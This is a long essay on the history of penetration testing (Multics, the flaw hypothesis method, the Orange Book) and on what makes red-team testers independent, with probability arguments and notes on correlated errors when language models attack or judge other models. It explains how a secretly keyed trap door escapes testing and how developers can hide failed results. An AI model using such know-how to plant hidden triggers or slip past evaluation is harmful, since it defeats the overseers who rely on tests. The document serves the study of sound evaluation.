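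In 2002, Karger and Schell thought that security had become worse. Developers had found "few, if any, fundamentally new vulnerabilities" since 1974 and had mostly ignored the protections that Multics already had. Karger and Schell still believed that any system open to professional attackers needed the redesign they had recommended. They also thought the trap door was the most important result, because it showed what testing could not detect. Whoever plants a trap door can make it respond only to a secret key, and a tester who does not know the key will almost certainly never trigger it.

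### The flaw hypothesis method

Clark Weissman and a colleague named Linde, of the System Development Corporation, a company that had grown out of RAND, turned this kind of attack into a procedure known as the flaw hypothesis method. Weissman had earlier led work on Adept-50, a time-sharing system designed for secret information. Linde published a paper on penetrating operating systems in 1975. The method has four steps:

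1. The team studies the system, including its manuals, design and code, to learn what it should prevent and how.
2. The team lists the flaws it suspects.
3. The team tests each suspicion and confirms or rejects it.
4. For each confirmed flaw, the team asks what kind of mistake produced it and where else the developers might have made the same mistake. The answers go back on the list.

The second step relies on experience of where flaws tend to occur. Pfleeger's lecture slides, *Computer Security from the Trojan Wars to the Present*, mention features added late, error handling, and operations that happen at the same time. Karger and Schell knew that the designers of Multics had removed a safeguard and begun an audit of the code that depended on it. They guessed correctly that the audit must have missed something in so large a program.

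The fourth step makes the method more useful than a search for single holes. If a programmer forgot to check the data reaching one routine, the same check may be missing elsewhere, and the developer can look for every mistake of that kind. The method also lets a team that finds no flaws report a list of those it suspected and ruled out. A reader can judge whether the list looks thorough, though it will never include a flaw that nobody on the team thought of.

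Pfleeger calls the method cheap, powerful and systematic, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and that its results vary with the people who use it. A typical exercise took three to six people three to six months, or 9 to 36 person-months, which cost little compared with redesigning an operating system.

### What a failed attack proves

When the Anderson panel reported in 1972, every tiger team it knew of had succeeded. The panel thought this was mainly because the systems were weak, and it doubted that such teams could ever show that a system was secure. Even after a developer repaired the flaws a team had found, nobody knew whether others remained. If a team found none, the panel wrote, one could say only that the system's security was "unknown".

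The reason is partly logical. A system is secure only if no sequence of actions open to a user lets him do something forbidden, so a single sequence that does is enough to prove it insecure. A team that tries a thousand sequences without success has shown only that those thousand do not work, and an operating system allows far more than anyone could try.

A successful break proves that the version under attack has a flaw, and another person can confirm this by repeating the attack, but it does not show how many other flaws there are. If an attack fails, that proves only that these testers did not get in with the access and time they had. How far that should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate, the chance that the testers would have found a serious flaw if there was one.

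When good testers fail to break into a system, that is some evidence that it is secure. A team's perfect record on earlier systems does not necessarily make such a failure strong evidence, because those systems were full of flaws, and it is much easier to find one flaw among many than to find the last one. The record may also be incomplete. In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell complained that managers whose systems had fallen to an attack rarely allowed anyone to publish the details.

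Anderson also estimated what repairs were worth. An attacker who knew an ordinary commercial system could find and exploit a flaw in a month or less, for under $3,000 including computer time. Once the developer had repaired every known flaw, finding another would take up to three months and cost about $8,000. The panel knew of one large system whose user and manufacturer made more than 250 changes after a successful attack. The repairs and follow-up testing took 10 to 15 person-years. At the panel's rate of $2,000 a month for an analyst, that is $240,000 to $360,000 of labour to raise the attacker's costs by roughly $5,000.

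These estimates come from people who wanted money for a different approach, and the panel measured none of them on the repaired system. Unless they are wrong by a very large factor, though, repairing flaws one at a time does not look like a good way to keep out a foreign intelligence service. It makes more sense against casual intruders, who may give up after a week.

### Systems built to be examined

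The panel's alternative was the "reference monitor", an idea Schell had formulated. It is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Existing systems failed on all three counts. One Honeywell operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off. The MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, built a demonstration "security kernel", a small core of about 1,000 instructions that contained all the protective functions. If the kernel was correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system could not endanger secrets. Schell, quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, hoped this would make evaluation more than "a mere game of wits with an attacker".

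Schell and others wanted a mathematical definition of security and a proof that the kernel satisfied it. A proof would cover every attack, including those no tester had imagined, and would remove the asymmetry. Progress was slow. Researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, began work on a "Provably Secure Operating System" in 1973. By 1980 they had a 400-page specification, and they suggested that the P in the system's initials might stand for "potentially". A group in Los Angeles verified a little over a third of its own kernel before the work stopped.

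Even a finished proof covers only what its definition of security covers. Programs can sometimes pass secrets by means that the definition leaves out, for example when one program keeps a shared file busy and another notices the delay. Human attackers were still needed because they can question the definition as well as the code.

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It ranked systems in four divisions from D, the lowest, to A. Within these divisions, higher classes required stronger protections and better evidence that they worked. The Air Force's improvements to Multics became the main worked example for class B2, the third highest.

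The department assigned evaluation to a government body that became the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA. It was much like the technical agent that Ware's task force had requested in 1970, and Schell took a senior post there. According to *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems*, written for developers, every class from C1 upwards required security testing. A team from the centre ran its own tests and examined the developer's test documents.

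Evaluators still attacked the system, but its grade no longer depended on attack alone. An evaluator who found no way in could also examine the design and the argument for why none should exist. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) covers penetration testing in the last of its ten chapters, after the security policy, the design and the search for hidden channels. Multics received its B2 rating in 1985, eleven years after Karger and Schell's report.

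The scheme's weakness was commercial. Honeywell shipped the stronger Multics to all its customers, but other manufacturers sold their secure versions as options, mostly aimed at the lower class B1. Many application writers did not know these versions existed. Manufacturers claimed that customers would not pay for high security, and customers replied that nobody had offered it in an ordinary product.

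### The owner becomes the customer

Attacks became more visible in the 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet. According to Pfleeger's slides, intruders took the New York Times website offline for a weekend and attacked the US Department of Justice several times. With ready-made programs for probing networks, attackers no longer needed much skill. A network consisted of products from many manufacturers, joined together and configured by the owner's staff, so the owner could not easily send it to Washington for a grade but could pay somebody to attack it.

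In 2002, Karger and Schell wrote that attacks by authorised "ethical" hackers were among the most common ways to conclude that a system was secure enough. Karger was working for an ethical hacking laboratory at IBM at the time. The idea had also spread beyond companies. In 2001, election officials in Broward County, Florida, wanted students to try hacking a mock election.

In some ways the new arrangement made for better tests. An owner can give testers lawful access to the system in daily use, including the passwords its staff have chosen and the mistakes they have made in setting it up. A laboratory evaluation of the product would miss these. The owner can also repair a flaw the same day, whereas the Air Force first had to persuade Honeywell that there was a problem.

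An owner wants a test to find flaws, but often also wants it to assure customers, insurers or regulators that an expert has tested the system, and these aims can conflict. The Air Force had no use for false reassurance, which would have put its own secrets at risk. A company that needs a certificate by the end of the month may be happy with a short, narrow test. Testers can work honestly within those limits and still produce a clean report that gives little evidence the system is secure.

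The owner also chooses the testers and may hire them again, so they have a reason to please the owner, although a firm that finds nothing may look incompetent after the next break-in. Some regulators have since limited the owner's freedom. In the European bank tests, for example, a public authority has to approve the scope.

Karger and Schell objected to what customers concluded from commercial testers' results, and did not accuse the testers of holding back. They wrote that penetration testing could find some flaws for repair, but that when a team found none, this "only indicates that the team failed to find any". The same would be true of a team with no ties to the system's owner.

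Control of the report also changed. While the Air Force was still working on Multics, Honeywell claimed in a press release that the Air Force had found some security problems, that they were all fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. This was false, and Honeywell's contract required it to clear such statements with the Air Force first. The testers responded by making a passage from the press release appear on the operator's console, where no ordinary user should have been able to put it, and a colleague from MITRE discussed the episode with Fortune magazine. They could do this because they worked for the buyer, whereas testers hired by the company that issued the release would usually need its permission to correct it.

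## What independence consists of

Karger and Schell did not work for Honeywell, but their time at MIT had given them some of the same training and habits as the people whose system they attacked. Whether they were independent of the developer depends on which tie one considers. Pay is the most obvious, but a tester can depend on a developer in at least seven ways, most of which leave some evidence in the contract.

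### Three kinds from software engineering

Organisations that buy critical software, for a submarine or a spacecraft, say, often want somebody other than the programmers to check that it matches its specification and does what its users need. Engineers call this checking "verification and validation". IEEE (2005), a professional association of engineers, defined three kinds of independence for the checkers in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition, and NASA's *SWE-223*, a page of the agency's software handbook, still uses the same three.

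Technical independence means that the checkers use their own methods and judgement. They took no part in building the software, and they work out for themselves what problem it should solve and how it does so. They also use their own tools, but if one is too expensive to duplicate, such as a simulator, they can share the developer's after checking that it doesn't hide errors. A red team's contract provides this kind of independence if it excludes anyone who worked on the product and lets the testers choose their attack programs and decide what counts as a successful attack.

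Under IEEE's definition of managerial independence, the checkers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. They choose the parts of the system to examine, the techniques and the timetable. They send their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, and the developers have no right to approve them first. In a contract, the relevant clauses cover who sets the scope, who can change it halfway through and who sees the draft. Van Riper had a good deal of this independence at the start of Millennium Challenge and lost it when the controllers began giving orders to his chief of staff.

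Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. IEEE worries that somebody will divert that money to fix a late product, or threaten to. The relevant contract clause is the one that specifies who can cut or delay payment before the report is finished.

An organisation can have one of these kinds of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided some of its money. Intermetrics, an outside contractor that also checked the software, could not freely choose what to examine. It concentrated on the code for ascent and descent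 and looked at other parts only after the programme had called them urgent.

IEEE grades five common arrangements as rigorous, conditional or minimal on each of the three kinds of independence. The "classical" arrangement is rigorous on all three. The US Navy used it for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The "embedded" arrangement is minimal on all three, because the checkers are the developer's own staff and sit in the same meetings as the programmers. (An embedded evaluator at an AI company is different, because another organization employs them.) The National Academies committee wrote that any independence an embedded team has comes "solely from the diligence and integrity" of its members.

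The two bodies disagree about a middle case, in which one large contractor manages the whole project and hires both the programmers and the checkers. IEEE considers the checkers financially independent if the contractor sets aside a separate budget for them. The committee was less satisfied, because the checkers still get their money and instructions from the same part of the contractor as the programmers. The committee seems right to worry, because a separate budget stops the programmers from spending the checkers' money, but the contractor also wants the project finished and can still keep that budget small.

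Neither body recommends maximum separation for every project. IEEE reserves the classical arrangement mainly for software whose failure could kill people, end a mission or cause very large losses. The US Air Force told the committee that the farther the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the programmers. Late findings are harder to act on because the programmers may have already built other work on top of the mistake.

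### Four more for adversarial tests

IEEE's definitions suit a project in which a customer orders the software and receives the checkers' findings. When a developer commissions an attack on its own product and then cites the result to the public, four further kinds of independence matter that the definitions don't cover.

Selection concerns who picks the testers and who can replace them. This was Team B's weak point. A developer that hires a security firm has normally chosen the firm itself, unless another body drew up the shortlist or could veto the choice. NASA projects don't choose their own checkers. When the agency's rules require independent checking, one NASA facility in West Virginia does it, with money from outside the project's budget, and a project that wants less checking needs approval from the agency's head of safety. This protects NASA's leaders from an overoptimistic project,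 but it does less for somebody who distrusts NASA as a whole, since the facility belongs to the agency.

Access concerns what the testers can see and use, such as source code, internal documents, staff and accounts with special privileges. It is part of independence because a developer that controls access can shape the result without influencing anyone's pay or judgement, although the people with the most access are often employees with the most ties to the developer. The developer can supply a test copy that lacks the riskiest feature, or close the testers' accounts after the first embarrassing discovery. Testers are independent in this respect if the contract lists what they will get, for how long and in which version of the product, and the developer cannot change the list in response to what they find.

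Publication concerns who decides what outsiders may read. IEEE's rule against prior approval protects findings sent to the programme's managers, not findings sent to the public. Many contracts give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove material from a tester's report before publication. Some removals are reasonable because a report may describe a working attack. The Air Force held back the Multics report until the developers had repaired the flaws. The contract should limit removals to details of attacks, set a deadline for publication and let the testers say that something is missing. It should also let them correct the developer if, as Honeywell did, it misdescribes their findings.

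Protection concerns what happens to testers who report bad news. IEEE says that checkers must be free from "adverse pressures, direct or indirect" from the developers, but a contract needs to be more specific. A contract with an outside firm can guarantee the full fee whatever the result and rule out legal action over any attack within the scope. An employee's contract can allow only someone senior to the manager of the failed product to dismiss or demote the tester. The "top cover" that the Defense Science Board wanted for red teams was an informal version of this protection, and it lasted only as long as the official providing it stayed in office. No ordinary contract can oblige a client to hire the same firm again, but a firm with a three-year contract has less to fear in the first year.

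These four overlap with the original three. A developer that can replace its testers at will has some power over their choice of targets, even if the contract leaves that choice to them. They are still worth checking separately, because a developer can allow independence in one respect and restrict it in another. For example, a company might give an outside team its source code, a large budget and a free choice of targets, but keep the right to publish none of the team's findings.

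### What two current rulebooks require

Rulebooks on penetration testing use "independent" more loosely. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose current edition dates from 2020, is the main catalogue of security requirements for US federal agencies. It defines independent penetration testers as "free from perceived or actual conflicts of interest" concerning the development, operation or management of the target. NIST last amended the catalogue in August 2025 and did not change this definition.

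According to the catalogue, impartial assessors do not assess their own work, share an interest with the organisation they are assessing, act as its managers or employees, or become its advocates. Yet NIST also allows independent assessments by "elements within organizations". The two statements are hard to reconcile if taken literally, since an organisation's employees can hardly avoid acting as employees. NIST most likely means that one unit of a large department may test another unit's system much as an outside contractor would. This would be difficult in a company of fifty people. For small organisations, NIST makes an exception and allows someone who answers to the system's owner to do the assessment, provided that independent experts then review the results carefully.

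NIST also suggests that a hired assessor may be independent enough if the system's owners "are not directly involved in contracting processes" or cannot influence the assessor's impartiality. On access, its description of a standard penetration test begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system. The official who will accept the risk of running the system decides how much independence is sufficient. This is sensible if that official would suffer from a bad decision, but less so if the official mainly wants the system running. The requirement for an independent team does not apply to every system. myctrl.tools' *CA-8(1) Independent Penetration Testing Agent Or Team* lists it under "high", NIST's label for the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

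Shops, banks and other businesses that handle payment cards follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current when the council asked for comments on it in June 2026, according to the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). The standard requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, which reproduces the rule for attacks that start inside the network, allows "a qualified internal resource" to carry out the test if "organizational independence of the tester exists". WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* has the same conditions for attacks from outside. The tester doesn't need to work for a firm that the council accredits for other work.

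A retailer could therefore use its own employee, as long as the employee works in a different part of the organisation from the people who run the payment system. The employee's salary, promotion and permission to speak would still depend on the retailer.

PCI DSS defines independence by where the tester sits in the organisation, and NIST defines it by whether the tester has a conflicting interest. An inspector can largely check the PCI DSS requirement with an organisation chart. NIST's definition covers more, including a tester from another department who helped to design the system two years ago, but somebody has to discover that history and decide whether it matters. Neither definition mentions publication or protection, which is understandable because these tests mainly serve the system's owner and the full report would be useful to a thief. A developer can therefore truthfully say that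 an "independent" team tested its product when the team was on the payroll and the developer decided what to publish. The European rules for testing banks are stricter on several points, including who approves the scope.

### Four testers compared

A company that wants someone to attack its AI system before release could use an employee who reports to the product's manager, an employee who reports to the board of directors, or a consultancy that hopes for another contract next year. A regulator might also send its own team. The table's grades for these four options are based on typical arrangements, and a well-drafted contract or statute could change many of them.

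| Kind of independence | Employee under the product manager | Employee under the board | Consultancy hoping for renewal | Regulator's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Weak: shares the developers' tools and assumptions | Partial: did not build the product but learned the trade in the same company | Strong: brings its own tools and has seen other firms' systems | Strong: uses its own methods, though it may know the product less well |
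| Managerial | Weak: the manager sets the task | Strong: can choose targets across the company | Weak: the client sets the scope | Strong: chooses targets within its legal remit |
| Financial | Weak: works from the manager's budget | Partial: the board sets the budget, from company money | Partial: has a fixed fee now but no promise of more | Strong: lives on public money or a compulsory levy |
| Selection | Weak: the manager chooses | Partial: the board chooses | Weak: the client chooses | Strong: the regulator chooses |
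| Access | Partial: sees nearly everything until the manager objects | Strong: sees nearly everything, and only the board can object | Partial: sees what the contract lists | Partial: sees what the law lets it demand |
| Publication | Weak: the company decides | Weak: the company decides | Weak: the client usually has a redaction right | Partial: can publish, subject to secrecy laws |
| Protection | Weak: the manager writes the appraisal | Partial: only the board can dismiss the tester | Weak: the client can go elsewhere next year | Strong: the company cannot dismiss the team |

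No tester is best on every row. The regulator's team does well on most of them, but it knows the system from outside and has to ask for what it needs. An employee who reports to the board can talk to engineers directly, read last week's error reports and learn about a feature that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about. The consultancy's fresh methods may be very useful on a system that the company's own staff have attacked many times.

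Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because a single weak row can undo several strong ones, as happened to Van Riper once the controllers were choosing his moves. How much each row matters also depends on who will use the result. If the board wants a list of flaws to fix before the release, access matters a great deal and publication hardly matters. A customer deciding whether to trust a clean report should start with scope and publication, since both can keep a serious flaw out of the report even when the testers are skilled and honest.

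The employee who reports to the product manager ranks last or joint last in every row. The table measures freedom from the developer's influence, not skill at breaking software. That employee can still be the first to find a flaw, having spent months with the product while the others had weeks.

### Independence of mind

A contract could give an engineer on the regulator's team all seven kinds of independence, and she might still test the product much as the developer's own staff would. For example, she may have sold her shares in the developer and work for a regulator that pays her, chooses her targets and publishes her report. But if she spent ten years at the developer on other products, she learned there which attacks were worth trying. Several of her former colleagues may be friends, and if she leaves the regulator, the developer and its competitors are the most likely to hire her.

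The engineer may lack what accountants call independence of mind. IESBA, the international board that sets ethical rules for the profession, describes this as a state of mind free from influence. It distinguishes this from independence in appearance, which depends on what a reasonable and informed third party would think. It also lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Several of these correspond to the seven kinds. For instance, a ban on testing one's own work deals with self-review, and protection deals with intimidation. Familiarity is harder to deal with, because a contract that sets who pays the engineer doesn't change what she has learned or whom she likes.

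There is a good argument that such ties matter more than pay. Pay mostly affects what testers are willing to write down. A consultant who leaves out a flaw to please a client still knows about it, and might tell a colleague or admit it if asked directly. But if a tester shares the developer's belief that a certain attack can't work, nobody tries it, and even an honest tester has nothing to report about it. IEEE makes this point about in-house checkers, who may overlook an error because they start from the same assumptions that hid it from the developers. The National Academies committee warned that embedded teams can approve a bad group decision "unconsciously".

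Some of the best-known red teams also fit this view. Van Riper was an insider who attacked without holding back, while Team B's panel on Soviet aims consisted of outsiders whose views were already firm. Their formal positions would have been a poor guide to how independently they acted. But these cases are famous partly because the people in them behaved unexpectedly. Historians rarely write about employees who kept quiet because a manager was in the room.

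Karger and Schell's work on Multics suggests that the argument can be taken too far, because the background they shared with the system's designers seems to have helped them find flaws. Testers who know a system well are often loyal to its makers' beliefs, but a tester can know the system well without being very loyal to those beliefs.

The usual reply is that only the formal kinds can be verified. A customer can read the contract to find out whether the developer has a redaction right, but can't check whether a tester has an open mind. Asking doesn't help, because every tester will say yes and most will mean it. If developers could satisfy critics by vouching for their testers' characters, the worst developers would do it as readily as the best. For this reason IESBA holds that "independence of mind is not enough". Formal rules can also make an open mind easier to keep, because a tester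 whose job is safe has less reason to persuade herself that a flaw is minor.

This reply is right about contracts but too pessimistic about other measures. Some rules address familiarity indirectly. A developer or regulator can rotate testers after a few years, make former employees wait before they test their old company's products, or hire a second team with a different background. A customer can check whether these steps were taken. The testers' working notes are even better evidence. If a team used the flaw hypothesis method and its list of suspected flaws covers only attacks that the developer already defends against, the team was probably thinking like the developer, regardless of who paid it.

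The developer can make this check much better than anyone else. It can read the notes, watch the testers at work and compare their attacks with the ones its own engineers predicted. It may reasonably decide that a stubborn employee who keeps surprising the engineers is more useful than a deferential outside firm. An outsider who sees only the contract and the published report has to rely mainly on the formal kinds of independence, even though a tester could satisfy every clause and still miss what the developer missed.

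## Why a tester's independence affects what a result shows

A customer who reads that testers found no serious flaw in a product still has to decide how likely it is that the product has one. The case for preferring independent testers is an argument in four steps about that decision:

1. A clean report is evidence of a sound product only to the extent that the testers would have found a serious flaw and the report would have mentioned it.
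2. Readers cannot see how hard the testers tried, which parts of the product they left alone, or which findings somebody kept out of the report.
3. A tester's interests affect effort, scope and reporting.
4. Readers should therefore give less weight to a clean report from a tester who depends on the developer.

A tester's lack of independence can affect a report even if every sentence in it is true. A consultant who hopes for another contract may stop looking a day early, accept a scope that leaves out the newest feature, or persuade himself that a finding is too minor to include.

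### The chance of a flaw after a clean report

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a clean report is worth. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the product has a serious flaw. Let d be the detection rate, the tester's chance of finding such a flaw. Let r be the disclosure rate, the chance that a flaw the tester found reaches the reader. If the tester never raises a false alarm, then:

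chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

If the product has a flaw, the reader hears about it with probability dr. So the chance that the product has a flaw but the report is clean is p(1 − dr), and the chance that it has no flaw is 1 − p.

Suppose 100 products go to an outside tester and half have a serious flaw. The tester finds 60% of the flaws and reports everything, which exposes 30 flawed products and misses 20. Of the 70 clean reports, 20 describe flawed products, so a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 29%.

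An in-house tester with better access might find 90% of the flaws. The table shows how much evidence a clean report from each tester gives different readers. The numbers are invented.

| Reader and tester | d | r | Chance of a flaw if p = 0.5 | Chance of a flaw if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, outside tester | 0.6 | 1 | 29% | 4% |
| Customer, in-house tester | 0.9 | 0.95 | 13% | 2% |
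| Customer, in-house tester | 0.9 | 2/3 | 29% | 4% |
| Customer, in-house tester | 0.9 | 0.4 | 39% | 7% |
| Developer, in-house tester | 0.9 | 1 | 9% | 1% |

The in-house tester is the better source for the customer if more than two-thirds of that tester's findings reach the customer. Below that share, the outsider's report is more useful, even though the outsider misses four times as many flaws. A customer who doesn't know the share can't tell which source is better.

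If its testers tell it everything, the developer sees every finding, so its own r is 1. After the same clean result from the same tester, the chance of a flaw can be 9% for the developer and 39% for the customer. A developer can therefore be sincerely and correctly confident in its own testers while outsiders are right to be less confident.

The formula ignores flaws that the developer repairs without telling anyone, so it can overstate the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report. For the in-house tester whose findings reach customers only 40% of the time, that chance falls from 39% to 13% if the developer repairs four-fifths of the flaws it keeps quiet about. The harm comes from findings that a developer neither publishes nor repairs, and customers have no easy way to count those.

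The detection rate also depends on which flaws are left. Developers often test a product, repair what they find and test it again until they find nothing more. This probably improves the product, but any remaining flaws are mostly ones the team doesn't know how to find. The team's detection rate for those flaws may be far below 90%, so its last clean report adds little evidence that none remain. A less skilled team that looks in different places may then be more useful.

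### Shared blind spots

The value of a second clean report depends on how much the testers' misses overlap. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw before testing and each of two outside testers finds 60% of flaws, one clean report lowers that chance to 29%. If their misses are independent, both testers will miss only 16% of flaws, and a second clean report lowers the chance to 14%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second report adds nothing and the chance stays at 29%.

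Most pairs of testers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap between two sources of error. Applied to testers, it gives the chance that both miss a flaw:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each tester misses the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ at 0.5, the two outside testers together miss 28% of flaws, and two clean reports leave a 22% chance that the flaw is present. Replacing the second tester with a much weaker one, who finds only 30% of flaws but whose misses are independent of the first tester's, would give the same figures.

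Working separately does not make people's mistakes independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases, as they report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

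The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some came from the problem itself. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

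These people were writing programs, not attacking them, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. It probably extends to testers to some degree, since a tester who also forgets the second possibility won't try it. If some flaws are hard for everyone to find, hiring a second firm with no ties to the first will help less than the 14% figure suggests.

When language models do the attacking or judge the results, their mistakes may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.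 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used one model to mark the others' answers. It tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In several cases it overrated models from its own company even more. A developer that uses its own model to judge attacks on its own model could have this problem without anyone intending it.

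Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same true and false claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the models' judgements were read from their internal activity with one method. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The formula explains why the effect is so small. For the two outside testers, the same drop in correlation would reduce the chance of a flaw from about 20% to about 18%.

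Human testers may be more varied than language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and forecasting is not much like breaking into a system. The comparison is therefore only suggestive, but it is still a reason to include some people on an automated red team.

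### What readers can infer from silence

A developer can address part of the problem by publishing the scope of the test, how many days the testers worked and which flaws they suspected. Suppressed findings are harder to address, because a report with a finding removed looks like one that never contained it. In 1981 two economists gave a reason to think that readers could infer the bad news themselves.

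Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misstate them. Buyers know he wants to sell, so they assume that whatever he conceals is unfavourable. So his best strategy is to reveal everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reaches the same conclusion using the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. A seller who truthfully promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a customer who is told "our testers found no critical flaws" should assume the testers found some flaws one grade less serious.

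Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that any other student has the average of the rest, 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing their grades too. That lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45, so the next group reveals theirs. This continues until only the weakest students have nothing to gain from revealing their grades.

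If red teaming worked this way, who controlled the report would matter much less. But the buyer in Milgrom's model can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom acknowledged is an extreme assumption. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers might withhold information whose release would not hurt their firms' future earnings. As Smith explains, unravelling stops when some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't tell these managers from those who are hiding something, so they judge silence less harshly than they would judge the hidden news.

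A developer can hide a bad result more easily when few developers test. Suppose that 100 developers each have a product, half the products have a serious flaw, tests are perfect, and developers publish only clean results. If all 100 test, the 50 with sound products publish, and everyone knows that the other 50 products are flawed. If only 60 test and nobody outside knows which, 30 publish clean reports. The 70 silent developers are the 30 who found a flaw and the 40 who never tested, half of whom have a flawed product. A silent developer's product then has a 71% chance of being flawed. If only ten test, that chance is 53%, barely above the 50% for a product about which nobody knows anything.

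The same uncertainty affects clean reports. Suppose a developer hires three outside teams, each with an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. A reader who starts with a 50% expectation of a flaw and thinks there was only one test will lower that to 29%. The correct figure is 44%, even if all three teams reported everything they found, because a flawed product had three chances to get a clean report.

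Developers can also choose an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who privately picks a test and can pass off a bad result as no result. The seller tends to choose a pass/fail test that is too easy to pass. Buyers allow for this and do not overpay on average, but they learn less than they would if a regulator set a higher standard. A commercial tester may have no reason to object. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a certifier who maximises profit by designing a service that leaves some sellers uninformed, so that sellers with bad results can pretend to have none.

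Real readers are less suspicious than the buyers in these models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could reveal or withhold information. These players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the players on the receiving end were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Customers of tested products rarely get such feedback, because a hidden flaw may not surface for years, if ever.

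Requiring developers to publish every result can discourage them from testing. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), sellers test and reveal the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to test if it is mandatory, because a seller that hasn't tested has no bad results to publish. A publication rule therefore works better alongside a duty to test, like the one European law places on large banks.

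A more modest remedy is to disclose that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement under which a developer could block publication of an outside team's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. This would remove much of the uncertainty that Dye's argument depends on, since readers would know that results existed and could ask why they were missing. The developer would have to disclose every test, because otherwise it could still run three and report only the one with the best result.

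Testers can also refuse to call a result clean when they have seen too little. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that evaluators of AI systems be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. With that finding, the tester would tell readers that d in the formula was low.

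### Reputation

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, because this gave the seller the greatest incentive to mislead them. Most testing firms, however, hope to stay in business. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the best-known account of how this can keep a seller honest. According to the summary in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989), prices are high enough above costs that a seller would rather maintain quality and keep earning profits than cheat once and lose them.

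A testing firm might gain $100,000 from a client's next contract by omitting a finding, but lose $1 million of business with other clients if the omission is exposed. Omitting the finding then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. A large firm with many clients therefore has more reason to be honest than a small one that depends on a single contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) relies partly on this mechanism when it proposes that AI companies use outside auditors, whose reputations would rest "almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments".

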